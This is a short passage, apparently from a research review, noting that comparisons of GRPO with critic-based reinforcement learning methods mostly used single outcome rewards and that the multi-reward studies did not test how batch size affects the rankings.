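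The main comparisons between GRPO and critic-based methods do not test any of this, because they gave each response a single outcome reward. Even SAO's writing experiment, which judged both quality and style, multiplied the two scores, so the critic received only their product. The smaller comparisons with several rewards, by Yuan and colleagues and by Girgis and colleagues, mostly favoured GRPO, but neither team tested whether the rankings change with batch size.
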